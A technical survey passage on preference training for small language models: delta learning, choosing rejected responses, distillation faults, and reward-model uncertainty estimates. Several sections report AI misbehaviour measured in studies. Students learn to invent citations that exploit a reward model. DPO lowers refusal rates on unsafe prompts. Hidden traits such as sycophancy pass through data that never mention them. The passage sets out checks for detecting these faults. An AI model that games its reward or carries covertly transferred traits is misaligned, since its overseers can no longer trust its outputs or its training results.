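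The order of the sources therefore matters. Zephyr reached 33.3% when it trained first on off-policy pairs and then on its own, but only 19.2% after two rounds on its own pairs. Qwen2.5, the smallest student, never reached the second stage. Two rounds of off-policy pairs raised it from 5.4% to 9.3%, while two rounds of its own pairs raised it to 5.8%. Students of one or two billion parameters probably won't reach the second stage either, and their gains are small with either source.

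Developers can also mix the sources within one training set. In one version, described in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, the student writes a single batch of responses before training, and developers add the resulting pairs to an existing off-policy set. This needs only one round of judging. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that the effect of mixing depends on the task, and that the quality of the chosen response often matters more than the share of on-policy pairs.

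### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that pairs of poor responses can improve a model that is already better than both of the models that wrote them, even though the quality of the chosen response matters a lot. The "delta" is the reward gap between the two responses. The hypothesis is that for some natural pairs, preference training improves the student beyond the level of the chosen response, even though that response is no better than what the student already writes, so supervised fine-tuning on it harms the student or at best does nothing.

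The idea came from a trial with UltraFeedback. Geng and colleagues removed every response by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B or stronger, and kept GPT-4's judgements of the rest. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on the responses GPT-4 preferred lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0. DPO on the same responses, each paired with a worse one, raised the average from 57.8 to 59.0. An 8-billion-parameter Llama started at 63.9, and fell to 56.1 with fine-tuning but rose to 64.5 with DPO.

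Geng and colleagues then defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response, so that they could control the gap exactly. Llama-3.2-3B wrote 5.9 headings on average when asked to include bold sections. The same model wrote the training responses, each with a specified number of sections, and a program checked the count, so the experiment needed no judge. Fine-tuning on responses with three sections reduced the average to 4.4, but DPO with three-section responses chosen over two-section ones raised it to 81.1. The average fell to 1.1 when the pairs were reversed and barely changed, at 6.1, when both responses had three sections. The model had therefore learned from which response in each pair had more sections, and not merely from exposure to DPO or to responses with headings.

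### Why contrast can teach where imitation harms

Fine-tuning trains the student to imitate everything in a response, including its faults. If the student writes six sections, fine-tuning it on a response with three teaches it to write fewer. DPO raises the probability of one response relative to another, so features that both share largely cancel. If one response has three sections and the other has two, DPO trains the student mainly on the difference between them, and largely ignores the fact that both have few sections.

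Geng and colleagues proved a version of this for a far simpler learner, a linear classifier that answers yes or no. Each classifier is a direction in a space of many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the correct one. Let α₀, α₁ and α₂ be the cosines of this angle for the student, a stronger teacher and a weaker teacher. Training the student to prefer the stronger teacher's answers to the weaker one's moves it, on average, along the first teacher's direction minus the second's. The student improves, at least initially, if

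(α₁ − α₂)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · overlap

where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers 70% and 60%. The cosines are then 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the left side is about 0.10. If the teachers' errors point in random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions, the right side is typically only about 0.01. The student improves even though both teachers are worse than it is.

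Assuming that errors are random is a strong assumption, because language models learn from much the same text and share many mistakes. Mistakes that both teachers make cancel out, but training worsens any mistake that the student shares with the stronger teacher and not the weaker one.

The proof also requires training to stop in time, because in this simplified model training keeps pushing the student in the same direction however far it has moved. With the numbers above, a student that never stopped would end up about 57% accurate, below both teachers. The jump to 81.1 sections shows the same problem in practice, with the trained model turning almost every word into a heading. The experiment counted more sections as better, but a person who prefers three headings to two does not want 81. The label doesn't indicate how much of a feature is enough, so training can overdo any feature that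 people prefer in moderation, such as length, detail or politeness. Imitation can also overshoot. Fine-tuning on responses with nine sections produced 24.6. Reward model distillation at least sets a finite target for each pair.

### Matching Tülu 3 with responses from small models

Geng and colleagues next tested the idea on the full-scale training recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models. For Tülu 3's original preference data, models with up to 72 billion parameters answered about 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers at a cost of roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the same prompts and 8-billion-parameter student, but had Qwen2.5-3B write every chosen response and Qwen2.5-1.5B write every rejected one. Instead of having the responses judged, the researchers treated the larger model's response as better by default, which *DCRM* (2025) lists among the standard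 ways to label preference data.

The student began with an average of 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. The small-model pairs raised this to 63.4, and the original Tülu 3 data to 63.0. Qwen2.5-3B scored 57.5 and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 45.8. Geng and colleagues reported the best of five runs with different random seeds, as Tülu 3's developers did, so the lead of 0.4 points means little. The tie is still remarkable because the small-model pairs came from much weaker models. Even pairs from models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters added 2.1 points, although the chosen responses came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 11.4 points below the student's starting average.

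They then built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Gains grew with the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Some selection rules favour pairs with a large gap for this reason, and researchers compare these rules against fixed pairings, such as always preferring a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's response to a 0.6-billion-parameter one's. Improving the chosen responses also helped, but only up to about the student's own level. At least for students that have already had good supervised fine-tuning, this qualifies the finding that the quality of the chosen response matters most.

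Two pairings left the student worse than it started, and they are the ones closest to judging a large model's outputs for a small student. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. The probability of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing rejected responses far better than anything the student could write. Size is also a less reliable guide to which response is better when both writers are strong, so human labels might have done better. But even with correct labels, the rejected responses would still be ones the student should learn from.

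*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis on long chains of mathematical reasoning, with an 8-billion-parameter student from Nvidia's Nemotron family. Pairs from a 7-billion and a 3-billion-parameter model, with the larger model's response labelled as better, helped about as much as pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 labelled by an automatic checker. When the 3-billion model still wrote the rejected responses, using stronger models to write the chosen ones brought little further gain in mathematics but steady gains in science and programming, which the training data did not cover.

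One result from Lee and colleagues fits the hypothesis less well. They took 3,500 problems and built pairs with every combination of right and wrong answers as the chosen and rejected responses. The student started at about 71.1% on mathematics. Choosing right answers over wrong ones raised this the most, to 73.0%, but choosing wrong answers over right ones also produced a gain. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. It may also be that DPO on reasoning text brings some improvement almost regardless of the labels, but reversed pairs did harm in the experiments by Geng and colleagues. The best and worst combinations differed by only 1.1 points, which is too little to show which explanation is right.

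### Why the student's own failures make poor rejected responses

When good chosen responses are available from a strong model or from experts, a common practice is to use the student's own failures as the rejected responses, on the reasoning that the student should learn from its mistakes. Cai and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 students with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They first trained each student with supervised fine-tuning on about 76,000 programming solutions by GPT-4o, then with DPO on about 24,000 other problems. GPT-4o wrote all the chosen solutions, which passed their tests, while every rejected solution failed at least one test. The experiment varied only which model wrote the rejected solutions.

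The table gives the percentage of 5,000 new problems that the students solved, averaged over four attempts. The first column of results is a control in which the student had more supervised fine-tuning on the chosen solutions and saw no rejected ones.

| Student | Chosen solutions only | Own failures, from before fine-tuning | Own failures, from after fine-tuning | Failures of smaller Qwen models |
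|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 57.4 to 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 59.6 | 58.2 | 61.6 to 62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 | 64.7 to 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 66.7 to 67.5 |

The three smaller students did worse when trained with their own rejected responses than with no rejected responses. Failures of smaller models helped every student, and generating them took between 1% and 50% of the computing. To check that the source caused the difference, Cai and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter student random mixtures of its own failures and those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. As the Llama share rose from 0 to 25, 50, 75 and 100%, the student's score rose from 59.73% to 61.58, 62.04, 62.67 and 63.28%. Replacing the first quarter brought more than half of the gain.

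The advantage is less consistent outside this test. On four other programming benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter student did slightly better with its own original failures than with those of the two smallest models. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 72-billion-parameter student did marginally worse with failures from three of the four smaller Qwen models than with its own.

Cai and colleagues attribute the main result to near misses. After fine-tuning on GPT-4o's solutions, a student's failed programs are mostly correct. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the student's program returns the largest number or zero, whichever is greater. It fails only on lists of negative numbers. DPO corrects the added zero, but the chosen and rejected programs both find the largest number, so the pair doesn't reinforce that step. If the rejected program instead came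 from a weak model and returned the smallest number, the pair would differ on that step.

Near misses should be responses to which the student assigns high probability, and Cai and colleagues did find that sources with more probable failures gave worse results. They also varied the probability directly by having each source write eight failures per problem, then picking either the less probable or the more probable ones while matching the fraction of tests passed. With failures from a 1.5-billion-parameter source, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 63.1% using the less probable ones and 61.9% using the more probable ones.

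But probability doesn't explain the whole gap. When Cai and colleagues used the student's own least probable failures, the score was only 59.9%, compared with 62.1% for a random choice of failures from the 7-billion-parameter model. The student's failures were the less probable of the two sets, per token, so something else makes its writing a bad source of rejected responses here. This may be because GPT-4o wrote every chosen solution. If the student wrote every rejected one, DPO can lower its loss by suppressing the student's general writing style. The result therefore doesn't contradict the gains Llama-3 made from its own pairs, in which the student wrote both responses.

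Cai and colleagues also tested whether any rejected text would do, by replacing the failures with gibberish of the same length. The students with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters then did about as well as with the chosen solutions alone, though the 7-billion-parameter student gained about a point. Next, they paired real failures with the wrong problems. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 60.9% with gibberish, 62.0% with mismatched failures, 61.7% with mismatched failures whose code fragments were shuffled into random order, and 62.6% with correctly matched failures. More than half of the benefit of real failures thus did not depend on what was wrong with a particular answer to a particular problem.

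### How far these results carry over to human judgement

Neither Geng and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues collected human labels. One study ranked responses by the size of the model that wrote them, and the other used a set of tests. Their results show that useful pairs can be made without human judgement, but they don't show which pairs people should judge.

The two aims can conflict. If a 70-billion-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter model answer the same prompt, people will nearly always choose the larger model's response, so each label adds little to what the developers already knew. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of the pairs from Qwen2.5-3B and 1.5B. Training on its labels gave an average score of 62.9, no better than training on free labels that assume the larger model's response is better. People might choose the larger model's response less often than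 GPT-4o did on these pairs. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65% of the time.

Human labels are most useful where a model's size is a poor guide to the quality of its responses. In the Tülu 3 experiment, the student's average score for resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on the best small-model pairs, compared with 79.1 after training on the original Tülu 3 data. Qwen2.5-3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen2.5-1.5B, so for these prompts the size rule probably labelled the worse response as better. People judging the responses could have reversed those labels.

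Rejected responses are also safer to use when the task can be checked. A program that fails a test is wrong, but a small model's advice on a difficult letter may be good, and labelling it rejected because a small model wrote it would teach the student to avoid good advice. On questions of tone, tact or emphasis, people's opinions may be informative precisely when two responses differ only slightly. Replacing these near misses with a tiny model's blunders would make the responses easy to label but lose that information.

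The student sizes tested also limit this evidence. The smallest student had 3 billion parameters in the delta learning experiments and 7 billion in the work on rejected responses. The closest evidence for a 1-billion-parameter student comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which gained a little from training on other models' pairs and nothing from a first round of training on its own pairs.

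### Spending a fixed label budget

For a team with a 1-billion-parameter student and money for 10,000 human labels, the evidence supports the following order of work, although no experiment has tested the whole sequence with human labellers.

1. Train first on existing human comparisons for similar prompts. They cost nothing, and the result is the baseline that new labels have to beat.
2. Spend 200 labels on finding out where the student stands. On 200 prompts, people compare one answer by the student with one by the models that would otherwise write the pairs. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a share of wins below 43% or above 57% is a clear result.
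3. If the student loses, use other models' responses. Several writers are better than one, and the chosen responses should be at least as good as the student's own. Pairs in which both responses are far beyond the student are risky for DPO. They are better used to fit a reward model, or the chosen responses can go into supervised fine-tuning.
4. Spend another 200 labels on pairs from a larger and a smaller writer. If people side with the larger one about four times in five, label the rest of those pairs by size and save the human labels for writers of similar strength and for prompts about safety. The threshold is a rule of thumb taken from GPT-4o's agreement with the size rule.
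5. After training, repeat the test from step 2 with 200 more labels. Once the student wins about half the comparisons, spend what remains on pairs in which it wrote both responses. The three tests together use 6% of the budget.
6. If experts or a strong model have already supplied good answers, take the rejected responses from a model smaller than the student, and check by hand that a sample of them really is worse. Training on the good answers alone is the comparison to run, since rejected responses from the student itself often did worse than that.

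In every round, the team should also compare the length, formatting and refusal rate of the student's answers with those of the chosen responses. If the student has overshot the chosen responses on these measures, as the model with 81 headings did, the team should go back to an earlier checkpoint before buying more labels.

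## Faults a small model picks up from larger models' outputs

Some faults are easy to catch, such as a student turning every word into a heading. Most are harder to see because the student's answers look better after training, and the judge often agrees. Finding these faults takes measurements other than the win rate.

### Style without the ability behind it

In supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers, the same layout and tone recur in thousands of examples, while any particular fact or reasoning step appears in only a few. The small model can therefore reproduce the layout and tone long before it can match the content.

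Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT answers that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20 to 15 for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 17 to 10 for the 7-billion-parameter model, while ChatGPT scored 31. The share of answers in an authoritative tone meanwhile rose from 57% to 98%. Replacing the crowd workers with GPT-4 did not help, since its ratings followed the same trend.

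With this fault, a model's win rate rises while its scores on questions with checkable answers stay flat or fall. One remedy is to narrow the goal, which works only for tasks the developers can name in advance. When Gudibande and colleagues trained on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test, the larger model's score rose to 27. Starting from a larger base model helped more than adding imitation data, but a team that needs a small model can't do that.

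Later results weaken the case for the paper's general pessimism about learning from other models' outputs. In the delta learning experiments, training on preference pairs from small Qwen models raised an 8-billion-parameter student's average benchmark score, so the student gained more than style. The evidence for 1-billion-parameter students is weaker. Gao and colleagues' student scored higher on MT-Bench after fine-tuning on its teacher's text, but GPT-4 did the grading, and a more polished style could account for part of the rise.

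### Asserting facts the student does not hold

Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model correctly gives the birth year of an obscure composer, and a 1-billion-parameter student has no information about him. Fine-tuning the student on that answer may teach it the year, but also trains it to supply a year when it has no basis for one.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with short factual questions and correct answers. They collected 170 answers to each question from Google's PaLM 2-S, and classed a fact as unknown to the model if none of the answers was right. A model fine-tuned only on unknown facts got 37.5% of new questions right at its best point in training, but 25.8% once it had memorised the whole training set. On facts that the original model knew reliably, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy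 also fell on kinds of question that the training set did not contain.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so most of the harm came late in training. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* reviews two findings from other studies that help explain the harm. After a model is trained on new facts, it assigns a higher probability to the names in those facts, even in unrelated contexts. And when a fine-tuned model is given a question it can't answer, its response resembles the training responses for unknown facts.

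Developers can detect the fault by collecting questions that the student answers reliably before training and asking them again afterwards. Gekhman and colleagues found that either stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage. They also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". When half the training set consisted of unknown facts, this raised accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer from 43.0% to 61.8%, and prolonged training no longer reduced it.

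However, the model then answered only 58.7% of the questions. Relabelling reduced the share of all questions it got right from 43% to about 36%, and the share it got wrong from 57% to about 22%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Removing unknown facts is also difficult in long answers, which may contain dozens of claims. Gekhman and colleagues used one model and supervised fine-tuning, and left open whether DPO has the same effect.

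### When DPO lowers the chosen response too

The DPO loss compares the two responses only with each other, so training can lower the probability of both. Fisch and colleagues analyse a simple model that ignores word order and gives each word a fixed score, and they use it to show where the lost probability can go.

Suppose the vocabulary has five words, all equally probable at the start, and the only training pair prefers "the cat sat quietly" to "the cat sat loudly". The three shared words cancel, so DPO raises the score of "quietly", lowers that of "loudly" by the same amount, and leaves the other scores unchanged. The probability of the chosen sentence rises slightly at first. But once the two scores have each moved by 3, "quietly" has a probability of 87%, and the probability of the chosen sentence has fallen from 0.16% to 0.007%, even though the loss, with β = 0.1, has improved from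 0.69 to 0.44. The most probable four-word output is now "quietly quietly quietly quietly", at 57%.

Real language models don't usually collapse this far, but the same effect can reverse what the labels were meant to teach. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen response's probability. They trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" as the answer to a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose. A language model represents each word as a vector, and DPO favours words whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Subtracting "Never" from "No" largely cancels the negative meaning they share, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

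The same problem occurred in safety training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt, and an automatic judge preferred refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model decided between them. DPO on these pairs reduced Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The refusal rate of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models were trained on their own responses, so on-policy pairs do not prevent the fault.

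To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues add up the vectors that the model computes at each position of a response. Writing H⁺ and H⁻ for the sums over the chosen and the rejected response, the score is

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

where the dot is the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and the higher a group's score, the more its chosen responses lost probability. Counting how many words differed between the responses did not predict the losses.

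Developers can detect displacement by recording the average log-probability of chosen and rejected responses on pairs held out of training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both averages fell on test pairs as well as training pairs. A small fall can be harmless if the probability moves to responses with the same meaning, so developers also need to check the model's behaviour, such as its refusal rate.

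Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented the loss of refusals. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more did not. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term for the chosen response also prevented this, though filtering raised the refusal rate more. The score needs only the two texts and the student, so a team could compute it for both possible outcomes before paying anyone to compare them, and avoid the large expense of discarding 85% of its human labels. But strict filtering also discards fine distinctions, which may be what the team wanted people to judge.

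### Exploiting the reward model

A reward model trained on human judgements of a large model's answers may learn cues that are reliable only for those answers. If the large model's citations are nearly always genuine, the reward model may learn to reward any citation. A small student that invents citations then gets the same reward, and reinforcement learning will make it invent more.

The formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective shows how a small reward advantage can make a rare error common. Suppose one answer in 1,000 from the starting student contains an invented citation, and the reward model scores such answers one point higher than the rest. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of such an answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the fully trained student invents citations in about 96% of its answers. With β = 0.5, the factor is only 7.4, and the share stays below 1%. However,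 the larger β would hold back a real improvement with the same reward advantage just as much.

In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, people liked the summaries more as training against the reward model continued, then less. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, also at OpenAI, studied this pattern systematically in 2022, using a fixed reward model in place of human judges. When they trained policies against imitations of that model, the policies' scores on the imitation kept rising, while their scores on the original rose and then fell. Larger imitation models and more labels delayed or reduced the decline. Neither project isolated the added risk when all the labelled answers come from a much larger model, so the size of that risk for a 1-billion-parameter student is unknown.

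The warning sign is a gap between the reward model's scores and fresh human judgements of the student's answers. A team can look for this gap before training by having people compare a few hundred pairs of the student's answers and checking how often the reward model agrees with them. If it agrees much less often on these pairs than on the large model's answers, adding some of the student's pairs to the reward model's training data addresses the cause. This fix is temporary because the student's answers change as it trains.

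### The judge's taste for length and confidence

Even a reward model that predicts its judges accurately passes on their tastes, and training can turn a mild preference into a much stronger one. Fisch and colleagues used a reward model fitted to human choices to relabel pairs of Reddit summaries, and the longer summary won in 61% of them. Better content may partly explain this. But if a reward model learned only that the longer summary wins 61% of the time, it would score the longer one 0.45 higher. A student that began equally likely to write a long or a short version would then, at β = 0.1, learn to write the long one about 99% of the time.

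Confident wording has a similar effect on judges. Gudibande and colleagues warn that crowd workers who lack expertise or have little time to check often choose answers that merely sound confident and correct. A small model may then learn a confident tone both from the large model's outputs and from labels that favour that tone.

Before training, developers can count how often people preferred the longer or more confident response. After training, they can compare win rates among answers of similar length and have experts check confident claims for accuracy. Balancing the labelled pairs so that the longer response wins about half the time removes the overall advantage of length, but it may also remove cases in which people wanted more detail.

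Fisch and colleagues propose a remedy that allows for different views of how much length should count. They fit five reward models to subsets of the data in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. They then train the policy to maximise its improvement over the reference model, as measured by whichever reward model scores that improvement lowest. A policy therefore gains little from writing at length if any of the five scores the longer summaries poorly. The method depends heavily on the choice of reward models. If none is close to people's real preferences, the policy is trained towards a poor target, and if their scores conflict everywhere, the policy hardly changes.

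### Hidden traits in unrelated data

A teacher can also pass on a trait through data that do not mention it, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a model to love cats and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They deleted every output that contained anything but numbers, and fine-tuned another copy of the model on the rest without telling it to love cats. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it sometimes answered "cat". One hypothesis is that the model's internal representations of numbers and animals are entangled, so learning the teacher's slightly unusual choice of digits also shifts its preference for animals.

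*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that subliminal learning did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models. That would rule it out for a 70-billion-parameter teacher and a 1-billion-parameter student, which cannot share starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result. After training on numbers generated by an OLMo model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 1.2% of its answers, compared with 2.0% before. Transfer from Qwen to OLMo also failed.

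But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that teacher and student need not share their initial weights, training text, size or architecture for a trait to pass between them. Its experiments used base models, which had not yet had chat training. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found transfer between different models, though much weaker than within one model. The original condition is therefore too strict, but a trait hidden in number lists is still unlikely to pass strongly from a large chat model to a small one.

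The effect is fragile even between copies of one model. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One Qwen student, trained to pick up a liking for wolves, mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt from its training but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models.

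Preference data can carry traits between models more easily. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes experiments with a method that selects pairs from an existing dataset according to how a biasing instruction shifts the outputs of a teacher, here a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. DPO on the selected pairs made the teacher and four unrelated students more sycophantic or otherwise misaligned than DPO on a random selection did. The trait came from the choice of pairs, so reviewing each response separately could easily miss it.

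A trait may appear only in a familiar context, so developers should ask the trained student about unrelated preferences and opinions under several system prompts, including the one used in training. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) uses a control suited to a biased judge, training one student on the judge's labels and another on the same labels reversed. If the two students differ in a trait that the responses never mention, this suggests that the difference came from the judge.

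If developers suspect a trait but can't name it, the text-optimization method searches for a system prompt that makes a model best fit the preference labels, and the wording of that prompt can reveal the trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method to detect and block an unknown trait during distillation. Its tests covered one 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA. The method assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks, so it could miss one that appears only after a particular trigger.

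### Measurements before and after training

Each measurement needs a value from the untrained student, so the team should collect the questions and held-out pairs before training starts.

| Before training | After training, look for |
|---|---|
| Score the student on tasks with checkable answers | A flat or falling score alongside a rising win rate |
| Collect facts it answers reliably, and estimate how many facts in the training answers it lacks | New errors on facts it used to know |
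| Record the log-probability of chosen and rejected responses on held-out pairs | A fall in both, especially if behaviour also changes |
| Record the refusal rate on unsafe prompts | Fewer refusals |
| Compare the reward model with people on pairs of the student's own answers | Higher reward scores without higher human ratings |
| Count how often the longer or more confident response won | Longer answers, or a win rate that vanishes at equal length |
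| Ask about unrelated preferences under several system prompts | Shifts that a student trained on random pairs does not show |

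## Estimating what the reward model does not yet know

Most rules for choosing which pairs people should label need an estimate of how much the reward model still has to learn about each pair. The model's prediction alone is a poor guide. Suppose that in each of two pairs, the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. One pair is two polite refusals that differ only in tone, and the training data contain thousands of similar pairs on which people split evenly. Another label on this pair would teach the model almost nothing, because the even split is label noise. The other pair is two translations of a legal clause, and no training label involved translation. A label on this pair could change the model's prediction a lot, because the 50% reflects model uncertainty.

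Telling these cases apart takes more than one plausible reward model. Suppose four reward models fit the existing labels about equally well. All four give 50% for the refusals. For the translations, two give 10% and two give 90%, so the average is again 50%. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, sets out a standard way to divide the total:

variance of the label = variance of *p* across the models + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

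Here *p* is each model's predicted probability. The two terms add up to 0.25 for each pair. The first term, which measures model uncertainty, is 0 for the refusals and 0.16 for the translations. The second, which measures label noise, is 0.25 for the refusals and 0.09 for the translations.

Label noise can be large. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) simulated human labellers with a reward model trained on Anthropic's human comparisons. Two simulated labels for the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time on average, as would happen if people split roughly 75 to 25 on every pair.

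### A single model's predicted probability

The estimate that needs the least computation treats a pair as uncertain if the reward model's prediction is close to 50%, which requires only scoring the two responses. But it gives the refusals and the translations the same value, so it can't distinguish label noise from model uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) suspect that it favours pairs on which human judgements are close to random. In their data, label noise varied widely between pairs and was often large enough to obscure model uncertainty.

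The estimate also misses confident errors. If the reward model predicts a 95% chance that people will prefer the worse of two translations, a rule that selects pairs with predictions near 50% will skip this one.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, and the disagreement between its members estimates model uncertainty. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* used one in 2017 to choose which clips of Atari games and simulated robots people should compare. The program drew many candidate pairs, had every reward model in the ensemble predict the winner of each, and picked the pairs on which their predictions varied most. According to Gleave and Irving, this reduced the data needed in around three quarters of the tasks. The 2017 paper calls the method a crude approximation and reports that it made performance worse in some tasks.

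To build an ensemble of reward models from a language model, developers usually copy one pretrained network several times, give each copy a new final layer with random starting weights, and fine-tune every copy on the labels. They can also vary the data, as Gleave and Irving do by training each copy on a random half of the labels, with each label counted twice. An ensemble of ten takes about ten times as much training and memory as one reward model. Fine-tuning with LoRA reduces both, because the copies share the original weights and differ only in the small sets of weights added to each.

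Differences between members' rewards can overstate their disagreement, because adding a constant to both rewards in a pair does not change the Bradley-Terry prediction. If one member scores two responses 3 and 2, and another scores them 10 and 9, both predict a 73% chance that the first response is preferred, even though their scores for each response are 7 points apart. Gleave and Irving avoid this problem by comparing the members' predicted probabilities. *RewardUQ* instead adds a term to the training loss that keeps rewards centred on zero.

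An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members make. If every member rewards invented citations, for example, the estimated uncertainty will be low.

### Many small heads on one network

An ensemble needs less compute when its members share one language model. Dwaracherla and colleagues ran each prompt and response through Gemini Nano, a small language model, and took the vector from its last layer as a summary of the text. Ten small networks, called heads, each turned this vector into a reward. Training changed only the heads, so the language model needed to run only once per response, and the extra heads added little computation. Melikidze and colleagues use the same arrangement in ActiveUltraFeedback, and the 2026 system of Asghari and colleagues has 100 heads.

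This is a simple case of an epistemic neural network, which takes a random index as an extra input. Each index value produces a different plausible prediction, and the spread of these predictions measures the model's uncertainty. With ten heads, the index is a number from 1 to 10.

The heads all train on the same vectors and labels, so they need something to keep them different. Dwaracherla and colleagues penalise each head for moving away from its random starting weights. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) describes another method, which adds a fixed random network, called a prior function, to the trainable one. Suppose the fixed part of one head scores the first response in a pair 2 points above the second, and the fixed part of another scores it 1 point below. If the labels imply that the first response should lead by 1, the trainable parts learn to contribute −1 and +2, and the two heads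 agree. If the fixed parts give the same scores on an unfamiliar pair, where the trainable parts have learned nothing, the heads give the first response an 88% and a 27% chance of being preferred. In practice the trainable parts also affect the scores on unfamiliar pairs, so the heads rarely differ by exactly as much as their fixed parts do.

A more compact design, the epinet, replaces the separate heads with one small network that takes the language model's features and the random index as input. *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Asghari and colleagues, 2022) reports that in earlier tests an epinet outperformed ensembles of hundreds of members while using less computation than an ensemble of two.

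The weakness of all these designs is the shared network. If its last layer represents a correct and an incorrect translation by nearly the same vector, every head will give them nearly the same reward, and adding more heads won't help. *RewardUQ* found that methods with a frozen network did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model. With a frozen general language model, they did worse than methods that also trained the inner layers.

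### Information in the last layer

Uncertainty can also be calculated from a formula, without training several models, if the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer's vector. For each pair, let *d* be the vector for response A minus the vector for response B. Classical statistics then gives the amount of information that the labels provide about the weights, called the Fisher information:

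information = sum over labelled pairs of *p*(1 − *p*) · *d dᵀ*

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies this formula to the last layer of neural reward models. The matrix *d dᵀ* records the directions in which the two responses differ. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the predicted result is even, so a label on a pair predicted at 99% adds only about 4% as much information as one on an otherwise identical pair predicted at 50%. Shen and colleagues compare the 99% pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which we would learn little about either player's ability.

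The uncertainty about the reward gap in a new pair is then

uncertainty = √( *dᵀ* (information + λ*I*)⁻¹ *d* )

where *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number that represents what the developers assumed before seeing any labels. Suppose the vector has only two entries, one for tone and one for legal accuracy. People have labelled 100 pairs that differ by 1 in tone and not at all in legal accuracy, and the reward model predicts an even result for each. The information about tone is 100 × 0.25 = 25, and there is none about legal accuracy. With λ = 1, the uncertainty is 1/√26, or about 0.2, for a new pair that differs by 1 in tone, and 1 for a pair that differs by 1 in legal accuracy. If the reward model predicts 50% for both new pairs, a range of two standard deviations runs from 40% to 60% for the first and from 12% to 88% for the second.

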